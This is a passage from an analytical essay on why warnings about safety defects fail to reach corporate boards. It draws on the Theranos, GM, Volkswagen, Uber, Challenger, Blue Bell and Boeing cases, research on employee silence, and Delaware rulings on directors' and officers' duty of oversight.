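In *How Theranos Misled Me*, Parloff (2015) describes how this worked on him as a journalist. He had heard that some customers needed a needle in the arm, and he asked Holmes why. She said it helped the company cope with the number of samples. He couldn't see how, and when he asked again, he was told it was a trade secret. He published a flattering cover story anyway, and later blamed himself for missing a "great, flapping red flag".

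So just asking Holmes would probably have failed. But the drug company Pfizer also asked her technical questions, and its representative found the answers "oblique, deflective, or evasive". After 2008 Pfizer had no meaningful business with Theranos. It had scientists who could judge her answers, and it did not need the technology to work. Walgreens and Parloff also received evasive answers, or at least had doubts, but went ahead. Pfizer differed partly in its expertise and partly in its willingness to treat a bad answer as a reason to stop. Theranos's directors also had a right to records and easy access to staff, which Walgreens and Parloff lacked.

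Holmes's voting control is a more serious difficulty. Wilson doubts that a more active board would have changed the outcome, because Holmes did not tolerate dissent and had already forced out the one director who challenged her. After 2013 she could have removed any director. That limited what the board could make her do, but directors could still have found out about the problems, and any she removed could have warned others. Theranos used its famous board to impress investors, so it would have had great difficulty explaining Shultz's departure if he had resigned in 2014 and told Walgreens why.

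Tyler Shultz and Cheung had much less influence than any director. Both were in their first jobs after university, and Theranos hired private investigators to follow Tyler. The two complained to regulators and talked to Carreyrou, who said he could not have broken the story without them and Rosendorff. Holmes's deceit is a good explanation for why the directors believed her in 2013, but a much weaker one for why George Shultz still believed her after Tyler's warning, or why Roughead asked her nothing after the newspaper reports.

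## Which mechanisms recur, and how strong the evidence is

The table below compares how far news of each problem spread at the four companies. For Uber, it covers only the 2016 data breach, because no court tested Benchmark's other allegations.

| | Uber | General Motors | Volkswagen | Theranos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew first | The security team, and Kalanick within hours | Engineers, who knew about the stalling by 2004 | The engineers who planned the software in 2006 | Holmes, Balwani and laboratory staff |
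| Where the news stopped | With Sullivan and Kalanick | In engineering committees and the legal department | With successive heads of engine development | Mostly with Holmes and Balwani, though one warning reached Shultz |
| Whether anyone lied | Yes, Sullivan lied to the new chief executive | One engineer told colleagues a falsehood, and prosecutors said staff concealed the defect from the regulator | Yes, staff lied to regulators | Yes, Holmes lied to investors |
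| Who exposed it | A committee of directors, then the new chief executive | A state trooper and a victim's family's expert | American researchers and regulators | A journalist, helped by former employees |
| How long the board was uninformed | Several months, and at most a year | About nine years | About nine years, unless Piëch's account is true | Up to two years after the launch for most directors |

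The last row depends heavily on the chosen start date. GM's lawyers had enough information to act from April 2013. Counting from that month, GM's board was uninformed for ten months, much like Uber's.

No court has found that a chief executive of any of these companies lied to the directors. The proven lies were told to regulators, investors and colleagues. Executives may still have lied to their boards, since prosecutors had little reason to charge them over it, but the evidence that they did is weaker than the companies' reputations suggest.

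### Six mechanisms in four companies

Six mechanisms recur in accounts of these cases. The next table rates the evidence that each one helped to keep the board ignorant or, in the last row, that outsiders had to uncover the problem. "Well supported" means the evidence includes admissions, court findings or testimony that nobody has seriously challenged. "Disputed" means it comes mostly from an interested party or has another plausible reading. "Absent" means there is no good evidence.

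| | Uber | General Motors | Volkswagen | Theranos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard classed as a lesser problem | Disputed: staff handled the breach as a bug bounty, perhaps as a cover | Well supported: "customer convenience" | Disputed: the company says staff expected a cheap repair | Absent |
| Legal secrecy | Disputed: the hackers signed a confidentiality agreement, but Kalanick already knew | Well supported: warnings stayed with the lawyers | Disputed: the company says it followed legal advice on timing | Disputed: lawyers pressed Tyler Shultz, but only after he had told his grandfather |
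| Deadline pressure | Absent | Absent: engineers rejected a new switch over cost | Well supported: no legal engine was possible by the launch date and within budget | Disputed: the SEC alleged a rush before the launch |
| Single source for the board | Well supported: Kalanick was apparently the only director who knew | Absent: several departments reported, and none mentioned the switch | Disputed: managers wrote the reports, but Piëch said he heard from elsewhere | Well supported: Mattis relied on Holmes |
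| Departure of dissenters | Disputed: Fowler's account of retaliation | Disputed: GM denied punishing Kelley | Absent: managers overruled the objectors, who are not known to have left | Well supported: Tevanian, Tyler Shultz and Rosendorff |
| Discovery by outsiders | Absent | Well supported | Well supported | Well supported |

Of the six mechanisms, only discovery by outsiders is well supported at three companies, and it is more a result of concealment than a cause. Each of the other five is well supported at two companies at most. We would expect some of this variety, because each company is the leading example of a different explanation. It still counts against any remedy that deals with only one mechanism. For example, a second source of information would address what went wrong at Theranos, but GM's board already had several sources, and all of them missed the ignition switch defect.

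### Why people keep bad news to themselves

Researchers can study some of these mechanisms without a scandal, by watching or questioning ordinary people. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes a 1970 experiment by the psychologists Rosen and Tesser. While each of 36 participants worked on a task, an experimenter came in and announced that another participant, who was absent, should call home for some good news or some bad news. The absent participant, really an actor, then arrived. All but one of the 36 mentioned the message. When the news was good, 82% also said so, but only 26% did when it was bad, even after the actor asked whether they knew anything more about the call.

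People readily reported that there was a message but left out the part that mattered. GM's staff did something similar when they told dealers about a fault but took out the word "stall".

In 1972 Tesser, Rosen and a colleague tested whether the listener affects what news people pass on. Participants received news for one of two actors in a waiting room, and then one of the actors came back. When the news concerned the other actor, 85% of participants revealed whether it was good or bad. When it concerned the actor who had come back, all of them passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. A product defect is the worst news for the executive who promised the product, so this result would predict that engineers discuss a defect freely among themselves while that executive hears little about it.

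*It's More Than Self-Presentation*, a later experiment with 309 people, again found that people were most reluctant to share news when it was bad, whether the recipient contacted them face to face, by text message or by email. The pattern fitted a private fear of upsetting the recipient better than a wish to look good.

None of these percentages should be applied to a company, because the participants in the 1970 experiment were strangers with no duty to report anything and no job to lose. An engineer's duty to report should make reporting more likely, but the risk to their career should make it less likely.

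In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in industries including finance, consulting and pharmaceuticals, for 25 to 45 minutes each. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at some point felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

The most common fear was of being labeled something like a "troublemaker", which 30% mentioned. Another 27.5% worried about damaging relationships they relied on, 25% thought speaking up would make no difference, and 22.5% feared punishment. A board that forbids retaliation would therefore address only the fear of punishment, which was less common than the other three concerns. Twenty-six of the 34 also suggested that colleagues knew about the same issue and were uncomfortable raising it. At GM and Volkswagen,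 many people also knew about part or all of the problem while the directors knew none of it.

The sample was small and unusual. The researchers recruited from part-time MBA classes at one university, told students what the study was about and offered a raffle for a restaurant voucher, so people with relevant experiences may have been more likely to take part. They asked about any issue at work, and the most common was poor performance by colleagues or bosses. Safety was not among the main categories. The 85% is the share of people who had ever kept quiet, so it is a poor guide to how often a given piece of bad news goes unreported.

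Hospitals provide better evidence on safety. *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate* surveyed healthcare trainees in Colombia, Mexico and Spain, 771 of whom had worked in clinical settings. In the previous month, 88.3% had had a concern about patient safety, and more than a third had stayed silent in a risky situation. But 68.9% had stopped a colleague from making an error, so most of these trainees did speak or act at least once, even though they were near the bottom of the hierarchy. *Heeding the voices of nurses* (Wen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) combined 34 studies of 13,394 nurses in China, Turkey and Korea and found a moderate level of silence on average. *Patterns and Potential Relationships of Organizational Silence Types Among Clinical Nurses* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 reports of qualitative research and examined how nurses' motives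 and their organisation's earlier responses related to what they later chose to say. Oakley's silence at GM, after he had seen what happened to Kelley, is an example of this kind of relationship.

Economists have shown that employees can stay silent without being timid. *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025) summarises a 1993 model by Prendergast in which a boss judges a subordinate by opinion rather than by an objective measure. The subordinate finds evidence that contradicts what the boss believes. Because checking the evidence takes effort, the boss relies on the earlier belief and concludes that the subordinate is probably wrong. A subordinate who foresees this will report what the boss already thinks. The model fits Volkswagen's diesel project fairly well, but it shows only that this can happen, not how often it does.

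The listener's response matters too, and researchers know much less about it. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool*, report that only two of 46 earlier studies of how people respond to safety concerns had measured natural behaviour. The rest relied on self-reports or made-up situations. Pandolfo and colleagues developed a method for coding real conversations, using transcripts of flight crews and air traffic controllers. It distinguishes between listeners who act on a concern or openly decline to, those who ask about it or add to it, and those who dismiss it or only pretend to listen. Two people who used the method independently mostly agreed.

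By this standard, listeners can disagree and still listen well if they engage with the concern. Balwani plainly dismissed Tyler Shultz in his reply, and the "GM nod" is close to pretending to listen. George Shultz is harder to classify because he heard his grandson out and disagreed, which might have been reasonable if he had then checked who was right. The coding method does not yet show which responses prevent accidents.

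There is some evidence that bosses sideline critics without firing them. Two studies described in a press release, *Employees who spot problems help the bottom line* (2025), found that leaders were less likely to give power to followers who raised concerns about workplace decisions. If this is common, counting resignations and firings will miss much of what happens to dissenters.

### The warning before the Challenger launch

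The best-documented case of a warning that failed to reach the top of an organization comes from NASA. On 28 January 1986, a seal in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets failed, and the shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, questioned people at every level about who had known what.

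Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, sealed their joints with rubber O-rings. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature could be about 26°F (−3°C) at lift-off. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past the first ring on that flight. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F.

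A NASA official replied that he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's staff left the call to talk privately. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching.

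NASA certified each flight through four levels of review, from the contractors at Level IV to headquarters at Level I. The engineers' warning went no higher than Level III. Stanley Reinartz, the manager there, confirmed to the commission that he had decided not to take it to Level II, although his deputy had suggested alerting the Level II manager, Arnold Aldrich. Reinartz and a colleague phoned Aldrich late that night but apparently did not mention the seals. The launch director, the head of the space centre, Aldrich and Aldrich's superior at headquarters all said that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would have stopped the launch, and he probably would have, although he was speaking with hindsight.

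The seals had also been a known problem for years. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eaten into an O-ring. As more damage appeared, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable, according to a later chapter of the report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. From December 1982, NASA listed the joint among the parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985 it placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, but a Level III manager waived the constraint for six flights in a row without the more senior officials at Levels I and II knowing.

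Despite the official rating, the booster managers did not count damage to the rings as an "anomaly", so NASA's anomaly-tracking system had no record of it. Something similar happened at GM, except that GM mislabelled the fault itself, while NASA rated the part correctly but mislabelled the evidence that it was failing.

The manager who signed the waivers, Lawrence Mulloy, testified that he had told "everyone" about the damage and that it was in the review records. Aldrich searched those records and found that an early review had described the damage and expressed limited concern, while later ones mentioned further cases only to say that they were not worrying. The commission rejected Mulloy's account, but he may have been partly right, because some news of the damage did reach higher levels, in words that gave nobody a reason to act.

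The role of deadline pressure is somewhat less certain. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer. Lund said the burden of proof had switched that evening, so that Thiokol had to prove the launch unsafe and could not. But the senior vice-president who made the remark about hats said NASA's comments had not made much difference to him. There is little evidence of lying or legal secrecy, and neither was needed to keep the warning from the people in charge. Those people ran launches full-time, so they were better placed than part-time directors would be to notice that they hadn't been told something.

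### How little a board learns from silence

The infusion-pump example had five handovers, each with an 80% chance of passing on the bad news. With six handovers, the board would hear of a defect about 26% of the time (0.8^6). The match with the 26% in the 1970 experiment is a coincidence.

Now suppose that 10% of products have a serious defect, and that the board has heard nothing about a particular one. Out of 1,000 such products, 100 are defective. The board hears about 26 of these and nothing about the other 74. It also hears nothing about the 900 sound products. So it hears nothing about 974 products, of which 74 are defective:

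74 / (74 + 900) ≈ 0.076, or 7.6%.

The board should have put the risk at 10% before any reports came in, and complete silence should have lowered that estimate only to 7.6%. If each level passed on bad news 95% of the time, the board would hear of 74% of defects, and silence would lower the estimate to about 2.9%.

No good measurements exist to replace the invented 0.8. The closest are surveys by the firm Sirota of more than 900,000 employees at 68 companies between 1991 and 2005. Personnel Today reported that 63% of non-managers and 74% of managers thought their organisation encouraged people to report important information upward, including bad news. With 0.63 for the first level and 0.74 for each of the other five, the board would hear of only 14% of defects. But people often report a serious danger without encouragement, so these figures are probably too low for safety problems.

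As with the pump, the levels are not really independent. Suppose half of all companies are open, with a 0.95 probability that a report passes each level, and half are fearful, with a probability of 0.65. The average is still 0.8, but the boards of open companies hear of 74% of defects and the boards of fearful ones 8%, which makes 41% overall. The simple calculation therefore underestimates how many defects boards hear about overall, but greatly overestimates the share that reaches boards of fearful companies. A director who hears nothing also can't easily tell which kind of company it is.

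The calculation also assumes that news of a defect has only one chance to reach the board, through a single route. With three independent chances, the board in the example would hear of 60% of defects. GM's engineers and lawyers returned to the Cobalt many times over nine years, but these chances were not independent, because one committee after another accepted the "customer convenience" label. NASA had several routes for news about the seals, but the managers who thought the damage acceptable controlled what was reported through more than one of them.

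In the calculation, each level either passes on the whole warning or drops it. Real warnings also get weakened, as when NASA's reviews passed on a mild version. A mild report may be worse for a board than none, because directors will think they have already dealt with the matter. The calculation also assumes that somebody has found every defect. If some have gone unnoticed, a board can conclude even less from silence.

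### The cases nobody hears about

All four companies are well known because their concealment eventually failed. There is usually no scandal or inquiry when a board hears about a defect in time and has it fixed, or when a company hides one successfully. The tables above therefore leave out the boards that did best and the executives who concealed most skilfully.

This makes it hard to say which mechanisms keep safety problems from reaching boards. Uber's directors depended heavily on one person for information, but so do the directors of many companies that have had no disaster. To show that dependence on the chief executive is dangerous, researchers would need to know how often it occurs where boards were told in time, and nobody has collected those cases. The problem is worst for discovery by outsiders. A defect that insiders report and fix seldom becomes famous, so a list of famous cases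 will contain many that outsiders uncovered, even if such cases are rare overall. Challenger also has this flaw as evidence, but the experiments and the hospital surveys don't, because the researchers did not choose people for having been in a scandal.

Research on fraud gives some idea of how many cases stay hidden. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate this. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies in 2001. After the scandal at its client Enron, its other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors became very suspicious of them. Nobody had expected this, so companies already committing fraud could not have prepared for it.

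The method compares the frauds that came to light at Andersen's former clients with those that came to light elsewhere, counting only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001. It assumes that the two groups were equally dishonest beforehand and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former clients. The share of fraud that normally comes to light is then

rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate of exposed fraud at Andersen's former clients.

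If fraud emerged at 1% of ordinary companies and 3% of Andersen's clients, for example, ordinary scrutiny would catch a third of fraud. The actual best estimate was also about a third (0.33, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). From this, Dyck and his co-authors estimated that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year (interval 7% to 14%).

Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies on any of eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting from 1998 to 2000, which supports the assumption that they were equally dishonest. The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's clients is surely too strong. If some stayed hidden, the true detection rate is below a third. The estimate also depends on how misconduct is defined, ranging from 0.29 to 0.52 across four measures.

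If concealed safety problems came to light at the same rate, there would be about two unknown cases for each known one. But fraud is an imperfect proxy for concealed safety problems. Dyck and colleagues counted misleading statements to investors, and because the companies had settled the cases out of court, they could not establish that anyone had intended to deceive. Some of the cases resemble Volkswagen's, because a company can mislead investors by hiding that it is breaking another law. For much of GM's nine years, however, the people handling the defect did not understand it, so a search for misstatements would probably have found nothing.

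Safety problems could also come to light either more or less often than fraud. Auditors examine a public company's accounts every year, while many products get no comparable outside check once they are on sale. But a dangerous product injures people, and their families can hire experts, as Brooke Melton's did. The estimate also concerns what the public eventually learned, so it doesn't show how many of the directors at those companies already knew.

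## Whether legal duties make boards seek out safety problems

A board that hears nothing about a product has little evidence that it is safe, so careful directors would look for problems. People disagree about whether the law gives them a reason to. Some argue that directors who can be sued for poor oversight will demand bad news early. Others argue that courts hold directors liable mainly for ignoring warnings they received, so directors are safer if they receive none. Both sides rely largely on rulings by Delaware's courts.

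### The duty to have a reporting system

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion did not have to set up "a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing. For three decades, directors could read this as permission to wait until signs of wrongdoing reached them.

Allen (1996), the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, rejected that reading in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Caremark, a healthcare company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches, had paid about $250 million after federal investigators accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Its shareholders argued that the directors should have known. Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a reporting system that brings them timely and accurate information. He left it to each board to decide how detailed the system should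 be.

When Allen announced this duty, he thought the directors in the case had almost certainly met it. Lawyers and accountants had reviewed the company's contracts and controls, and the board had received their advice. He approved a settlement, though he did not think its changes to the company's practices were very significant.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in 2006, in a suit against directors of AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines because employees had not complied with the federal Bank Secrecy Act. Morris James' *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a law firm's summary of the ruling, describes two ways directors can be liable. In a no-system claim, shareholders must show that the directors "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system. In a red-flags claim, they must show that the directors had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by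 ignoring its warnings. The AmSouth directors won because they had put a good deal of effort into compliance.

Both claims require bad faith, which here means that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. One reason is that Delaware lets a company's charter free its directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross negligence, and GM's charter did so. A charter can't protect directors from liability for disloyalty, which the courts hold includes knowingly neglecting oversight.

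The other reason is a policy choice. Allen thought judges looking back at a disaster were badly placed to second-guess honest directors. He argued that a test that was hard for plaintiffs to meet would make qualified people more willing to serve on boards, while still acting as "a stimulus to good faith performance of duty". He cited no evidence for either effect. He conceded that such a claim was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

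Shareholders face another obstacle before they can try to prove any of this. The company suffered the loss, so the right to sue belongs to the company, and its board normally decides whether to sue. To sue on the company's behalf without asking the board, shareholders must give specific facts showing that most of the directors could not decide fairly, usually because they would probably be liable themselves. Shareholders must give these facts before they can question anyone under oath.

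### Why the suit against GM's directors failed

GM's shareholders sued the directors because the board had not known about the defective ignition switch until February 2014. They argued that the board should have required staff to tell it about serious defects, regulators' inquiries and outside lawyers' warnings of punitive damages. They also argued that the board had made a poor system worse by abolishing its risk committee and giving the chief risk officer's duties to the auditor.

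In *Appellees' Answering Brief*, the directors' lawyers, Lafferty, Waesco and colleagues (2015), replied that the board had received plenty of information about safety. The board's papers for March 2010 described GM's recall rate as equal to or better than its competitors'. Warranty claims had fallen for several years, which the lawyers took as a sign that the cars had fewer defects, not that GM was failing to recall them. The chief risk officer had also told a board committee in 2011 that staff passed problems up to senior executives or the board as needed. The lawyers added that the board of a large company can't foresee every item it will later wish it had seen.

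These figures would have reassured most directors, but they were a poor way to detect this defect. GM had not yet recalled the cars, so the switch did not raise GM's recall rate. People are also unlikely to make a warranty claim for an airbag that failed in a fatal crash.

Glasscock, the judge, dismissed the suit in June 2015. He found that the shareholders objected to the quality of GM's reporting system but did not claim that the company lacked one. In his view, the rule that sent only settlements above $5 million to the general counsel suggested at most that the company was too bureaucratic, not that its directors knew they were neglecting their duty.

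The red-flags claim failed because the shareholders identified no warning that the board received and ignored. When Glasscock pressed their lawyer for a motive, the lawyer cited GM's culture, including the "GM nod". Glasscock answered that Barra was describing managers and that nothing in the documents showed directors behaving the same way. He accepted that the facts might suggest negligence, but even gross negligence would not have been enough. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his decision in a single paragraph on 11 February 2016, the day after the parties submitted the case.

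J. Robert Brown Jr. criticised the ruling in *The Management Friendly Nature of Delaware Courts*, a post on the corporate governance blog The Race to the Bottom. He compared boards to ostriches in the post's full title, and complained that there would be no trial, no chance to question witnesses and no holding that directors must be better informed about problems inside the company.

Three imaginary boards that oversee the same dangerous product illustrate the critics' point. The first receives a monthly list of fatal accidents and does nothing, so shareholders have a strong red-flags claim against it. The second receives the same list and pays for a recall, which protects it from a suit but costs the company a lot. The third receives a general report on quality that does not mention the deaths. After the GM ruling, the third board looks about as safe from a suit as the second, and it has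 spent nothing, so a director who cared only about liability would have little reason to ask for the list.

This argument has a limit, because a director who deliberately avoids information is acting in bad faith and can be liable. But shareholders would have to show what the director was thinking, and boards seldom record a decision to stay ignorant. Glasscock's approach also has an advantage. If courts held directors liable for any inadequate system, shareholders would win a suit after almost every disaster, since somebody can always name a report that would have prevented it. The drawback is that courts protect directors who are honestly ignorant of a problem but could easily have learned about it.

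### Blue Bell and Boeing

Shareholders did better in a suit over contaminated ice cream. In 2015 Blue Bell Creameries recalled all its products after an outbreak of listeria bacteria killed three people. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim against the directors for much the same reason as in the GM case, finding that the shareholder was really attacking how well the controls worked. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, and Chief Justice Strine (2019) explained why.

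According to the complaint, Blue Bell's managers had known about the danger for some time. Inspectors had repeatedly reported faults such as condensation dripping into ice cream cartons. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Two of the 2014 results came back on 20 and 24 January, but the minutes of the 29 January board meeting contain nothing about them. In September 2014 the directors heard that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. They apparently first discussed the outbreak in February 2015, two days after the first recall.

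Blue Bell's board had no committee responsible for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors replied that the company had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent government inspections, and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. Strine rejected this defense because the manuals and inspections showed what managers were doing, not that the board had tried to inform itself. He also reasoned that managers at any company are likely to mention operations at a board meeting, so the duty would be meaningless if that counted as a reporting system. Blue Bell made almost nothing except ice cream, and Strine called food safety "essential and mission critical" to it.

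Wilson thought that Theranos's directors resembled Blue Bell's because they had no system for checking whether Theranos's laboratory followed the regulations. The comparison seems fair, and some of Theranos's directors had also received direct warnings.

Boeing's shareholders sued its directors after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 189 people off Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019. In both crashes, software called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) allowed the shareholders to go ahead with claims that the directors had no system for monitoring safety and that they ignored red flags.

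Before the crashes, Boeing's board had five committees, none of which was responsible for aircraft safety. Employees could report safety concerns to an internal Safety Review Board, but it was run by mid-level managers and had no link to the directors. Boeing had found that an MCAS failure could be "catastrophic" if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but assumed that pilots would respond within four. In summer 2018 an experienced manager at the factory wrote to the head of the 737 programme that "all my internal warning bells are going off". Some complaints like this reached senior executives, but none reached the board.

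After the first crash, the US aviation regulator estimated that the existing fleet would have a fatal crash every two to three years unless Boeing corrected the software. Boeing's assessment matched this estimate. Yet the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, wrote to the directors on 5 November that the company believed the fleet was safe. On 13 November he told them that a *Wall Street Journal* report that Boeing had withheld information about the software was "categorically false". If the complaint is accurate, these statements were at best half-truths, and the directors were badly informed partly because Muilenburg misled them.

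Zurn still thought the directors could be liable, because the crash and the newspaper reports were public. A red flag can therefore reach directors through the press, even when their chief executive tells them to disregard it. The board's first call about the crash, on 23 November, was optional. In December the board spent five minutes on a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In late February it decided to delay any investigation of its own until the regulators had finished, and the second crash came less than two weeks later.

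It is hard to say exactly why Boeing's shareholders succeeded where GM's failed. Boeing's audit committee also oversaw risk, and staff gave the board a yearly review of the company's main risks. Zurn gave these little weight because they did not cover aircraft safety. GM had no committee responsible for all vehicle safety either. But its directors received reports on recalls and quality, and Glasscock reasoned that reports on car quality necessarily involve safety. Another judge could have treated them as reports about warranty costs. GM's shareholders might have done better after the Blue Bell ruling, though in that ruling Strine cited the GM case as an example of a board that did have a system.

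Neither ruling found that the directors had broken the law. At this stage, judges must assume the facts in a complaint are true. Boeing's directors agreed to a $237.5 million settlement without a trial, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*. A sum that large should get other directors' attention, but less than it might seem, because large companies usually buy insurance for their directors against such claims.

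### Officers must report red flags upward

Directors are rarely the first to know about a problem, so an oversight duty on executives could matter more than one on directors. Delaware's courts had expressly recognised this duty only for directors until *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) extended it to officers, the senior executives who run a company.

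In the case, shareholders alleged that McDonald's head of human resources had ignored widespread sexual harassment, harassed employees himself and not told the directors about the problem. Employees had made coordinated complaints to a federal agency and then walked out in 30 cities. They later protested again with a one-day strike in ten. Laster ruled that officers must make a good-faith effort to set up reporting systems, and must address red flags in their own area or report them upward. An officer who receives credible information that the company is breaking the law can't ignore it because it concerns another department. Officers, like directors, are liable only if they act in bad faith.

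This duty to pass on red flags fits Uber's data breach better than GM's ignition switch defect. At GM, the people who knew most were engineers and staff lawyers, most of them too junior to count as officers. The general counsel was an officer, but he said he did not know about the defect. The duty does not help much when junior employees fail to recognise red flags or keep them to themselves.

Shareholders also find the duty hard to enforce. Five weeks after the ruling on officers, Laster dismissed the whole suit, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023). He found no valid claim that the directors had ignored red flags. Without such a claim, the directors could normally decide whether McDonald's should sue its former executive. Boeing's shareholders had met the same obstacle when Zurn dismissed their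 claims against the company's officers.

At Blue Bell, the claims against the chief executive survived because so many directors were close to his family. The shareholder needed to show that eight directors could not judge him fairly, and the lower court had counted seven. Strine added an eighth, a former finance chief who owed his career to the family. So the more independent a board is, the harder it is for shareholders to sue an executive who kept it uninformed. This makes sense if independent directors will sue the executive themselves, but they may not want to publicise how little they knew.

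### Whether the rulings changed what boards do

Much of the evidence is advice from law firms. After the Boeing ruling, Holland & Knight's *Recent Delaware Decision Highlights Heightened Board Oversight Requirements in Caremark Cases* (2021) told boards to check that their committees' duties and regular reports matched the main risks of the business. Radin and Glasser (2021), in *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight*, urged boards to keep records that demonstrate their oversight of safety. This advice shows that lawyers were telling directors about the rulings, but not that directors learned of more defects as a result. A board could follow it by adding a safety item to every agenda and hearing the same reassuring summary each time. Still, keeping honest minutes of a safety discussion requires the board to hold one, and someone may ask a useful question during it.

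The dates at GM and Boeing suggest that disasters change boards more than court rulings do. GM's board created a separate risk committee in June 2014, a year before Glasscock's decision. Boeing's board set up a temporary committee on aircraft safety in April 2019, two months before the Blue Bell ruling, and a permanent one that August. Directors may have feared lawsuits in both cases, but they also faced regulators, reporters and angry customers.

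Arthur Collins, a Boeing director, proposed in March 2019 that the board devote a whole meeting to quality. He cited his experience at the medical device company Medtronic, where board meetings covered product safety first, before financial results. He also wanted to avoid giving the impression that the board had lost confidence in management. A temporary board committee then held eighteen fact-finding sessions, and its chairman was the only director present at more than half of them.

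Boeing's board had no committee for aircraft safety more than twenty years after Allen described the duty, which is the strongest evidence against his "stimulus". But Boeing is only one company, and these rulings would not include boards that responded to the duty and prevented a disaster. Spencer Stuart's 2025 survey covers far more boards and found that few had a safety committee six years after the Blue Bell ruling, but it doesn't show how much directors heard about safety. A better test would compare how often boards heard about serious defects at companies with dangerous products, in Delaware and elsewhere, before and after 2019.

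### Shareholders' access to company records

Suits like these depend on documents that shareholders obtain before they sue. A Blue Bell shareholder asked for the company's records and used the minutes to show what the board had never discussed. Strine wrote that Delaware law encourages shareholders to request records first.

In March 2025 Delaware amended its General Corporation Law to narrow which company records shareholders can get. The amended law generally limits them to a list of formal records, including board minutes and the materials directors received in connection with the board's actions. Shareholders must also describe their purpose and the records they want in reasonable detail. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce an equivalent. The court can order other records, such as emails, only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and offers clear and convincing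 evidence that those records are essential.

This change should weaken no-system claims fairly little, because shareholders can still get minutes that never mention safety, and these are often the best evidence. It will probably weaken red-flags claims more, since shareholders have to show what the directors knew. Zurn's account of Boeing relies on many emails. In one, Collins sent Muilenburg a summary of the *Wall Street Journal* article and said he was sure Muilenburg would brief the board. Under the new rules, shareholders might never see a message like that. The change also gives a cautious director some reason to hear about a problem in a private email or phone call instead of asking for a written report to the whole board. Other directors may then never learn of the problem.

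## Whether independent directors and separate reporting channels help

Fear of lawsuits gives directors only a weak reason to look for safety problems, so reformers have mostly tried to change who sits on the board and how information reaches it. After a scandal, investors usually ask for more independent directors, who should find it easier to question the chief executive because they owe him or her nothing. Some economists object that chief executives will tell such a board less. If they are right, adding independent directors could make a board more willing to challenge the chief executive but less informed.

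### Why a tougher board might hear less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models this objection mathematically. In the model, the board both advises and monitors the chief executive, and it does both better when it knows more. The chief executive decides whether to share information that the directors lack. Sharing it brings better advice, which makes the company more valuable. But chief executives also like being in control, and they sometimes prefer projects that don't suit the shareholders. An informed board is more likely to overrule them, especially if it is independent.

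In a much simplified version, the chief executive shares the information if

value of better advice > added risk of being overruled × cost of being overruled.

Suppose the board's advice is worth 10 to the chief executive, and being overruled would be a loss of 40. If telling a friendly board raises the risk of being overruled by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 4, so the chief executive tells the board. With an independent board, the risk might rise by 40 points. The expected loss is then 16, and the chief executive keeps quiet. These numbers are invented, but Adams and Ferreira reached the same result. Shareholders can be better off with a friendly board, because better-informed decisions may more than make up for the control they lose.

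The argument is weaker for safety problems than for business strategy. A chief executive considering a takeover may want the directors' opinion. One who has just learned that a product can kill people probably doesn't need their help with the engineering, and they may well delay the launch, which is what the chief executive fears. If the advice is worth only 1, the chief executive doesn't tell the friendly board either. Holmes had a very friendly board, and she told it very little about the failures in the laboratory. The model also assumes that the chief executive already has the information, so it explains little about GM.

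### What happened when stock exchanges required independence

In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Many already did, so researchers could compare them with the companies that had to change their boards. This is a fairer test than comparing companies that chose different boards for their own reasons.

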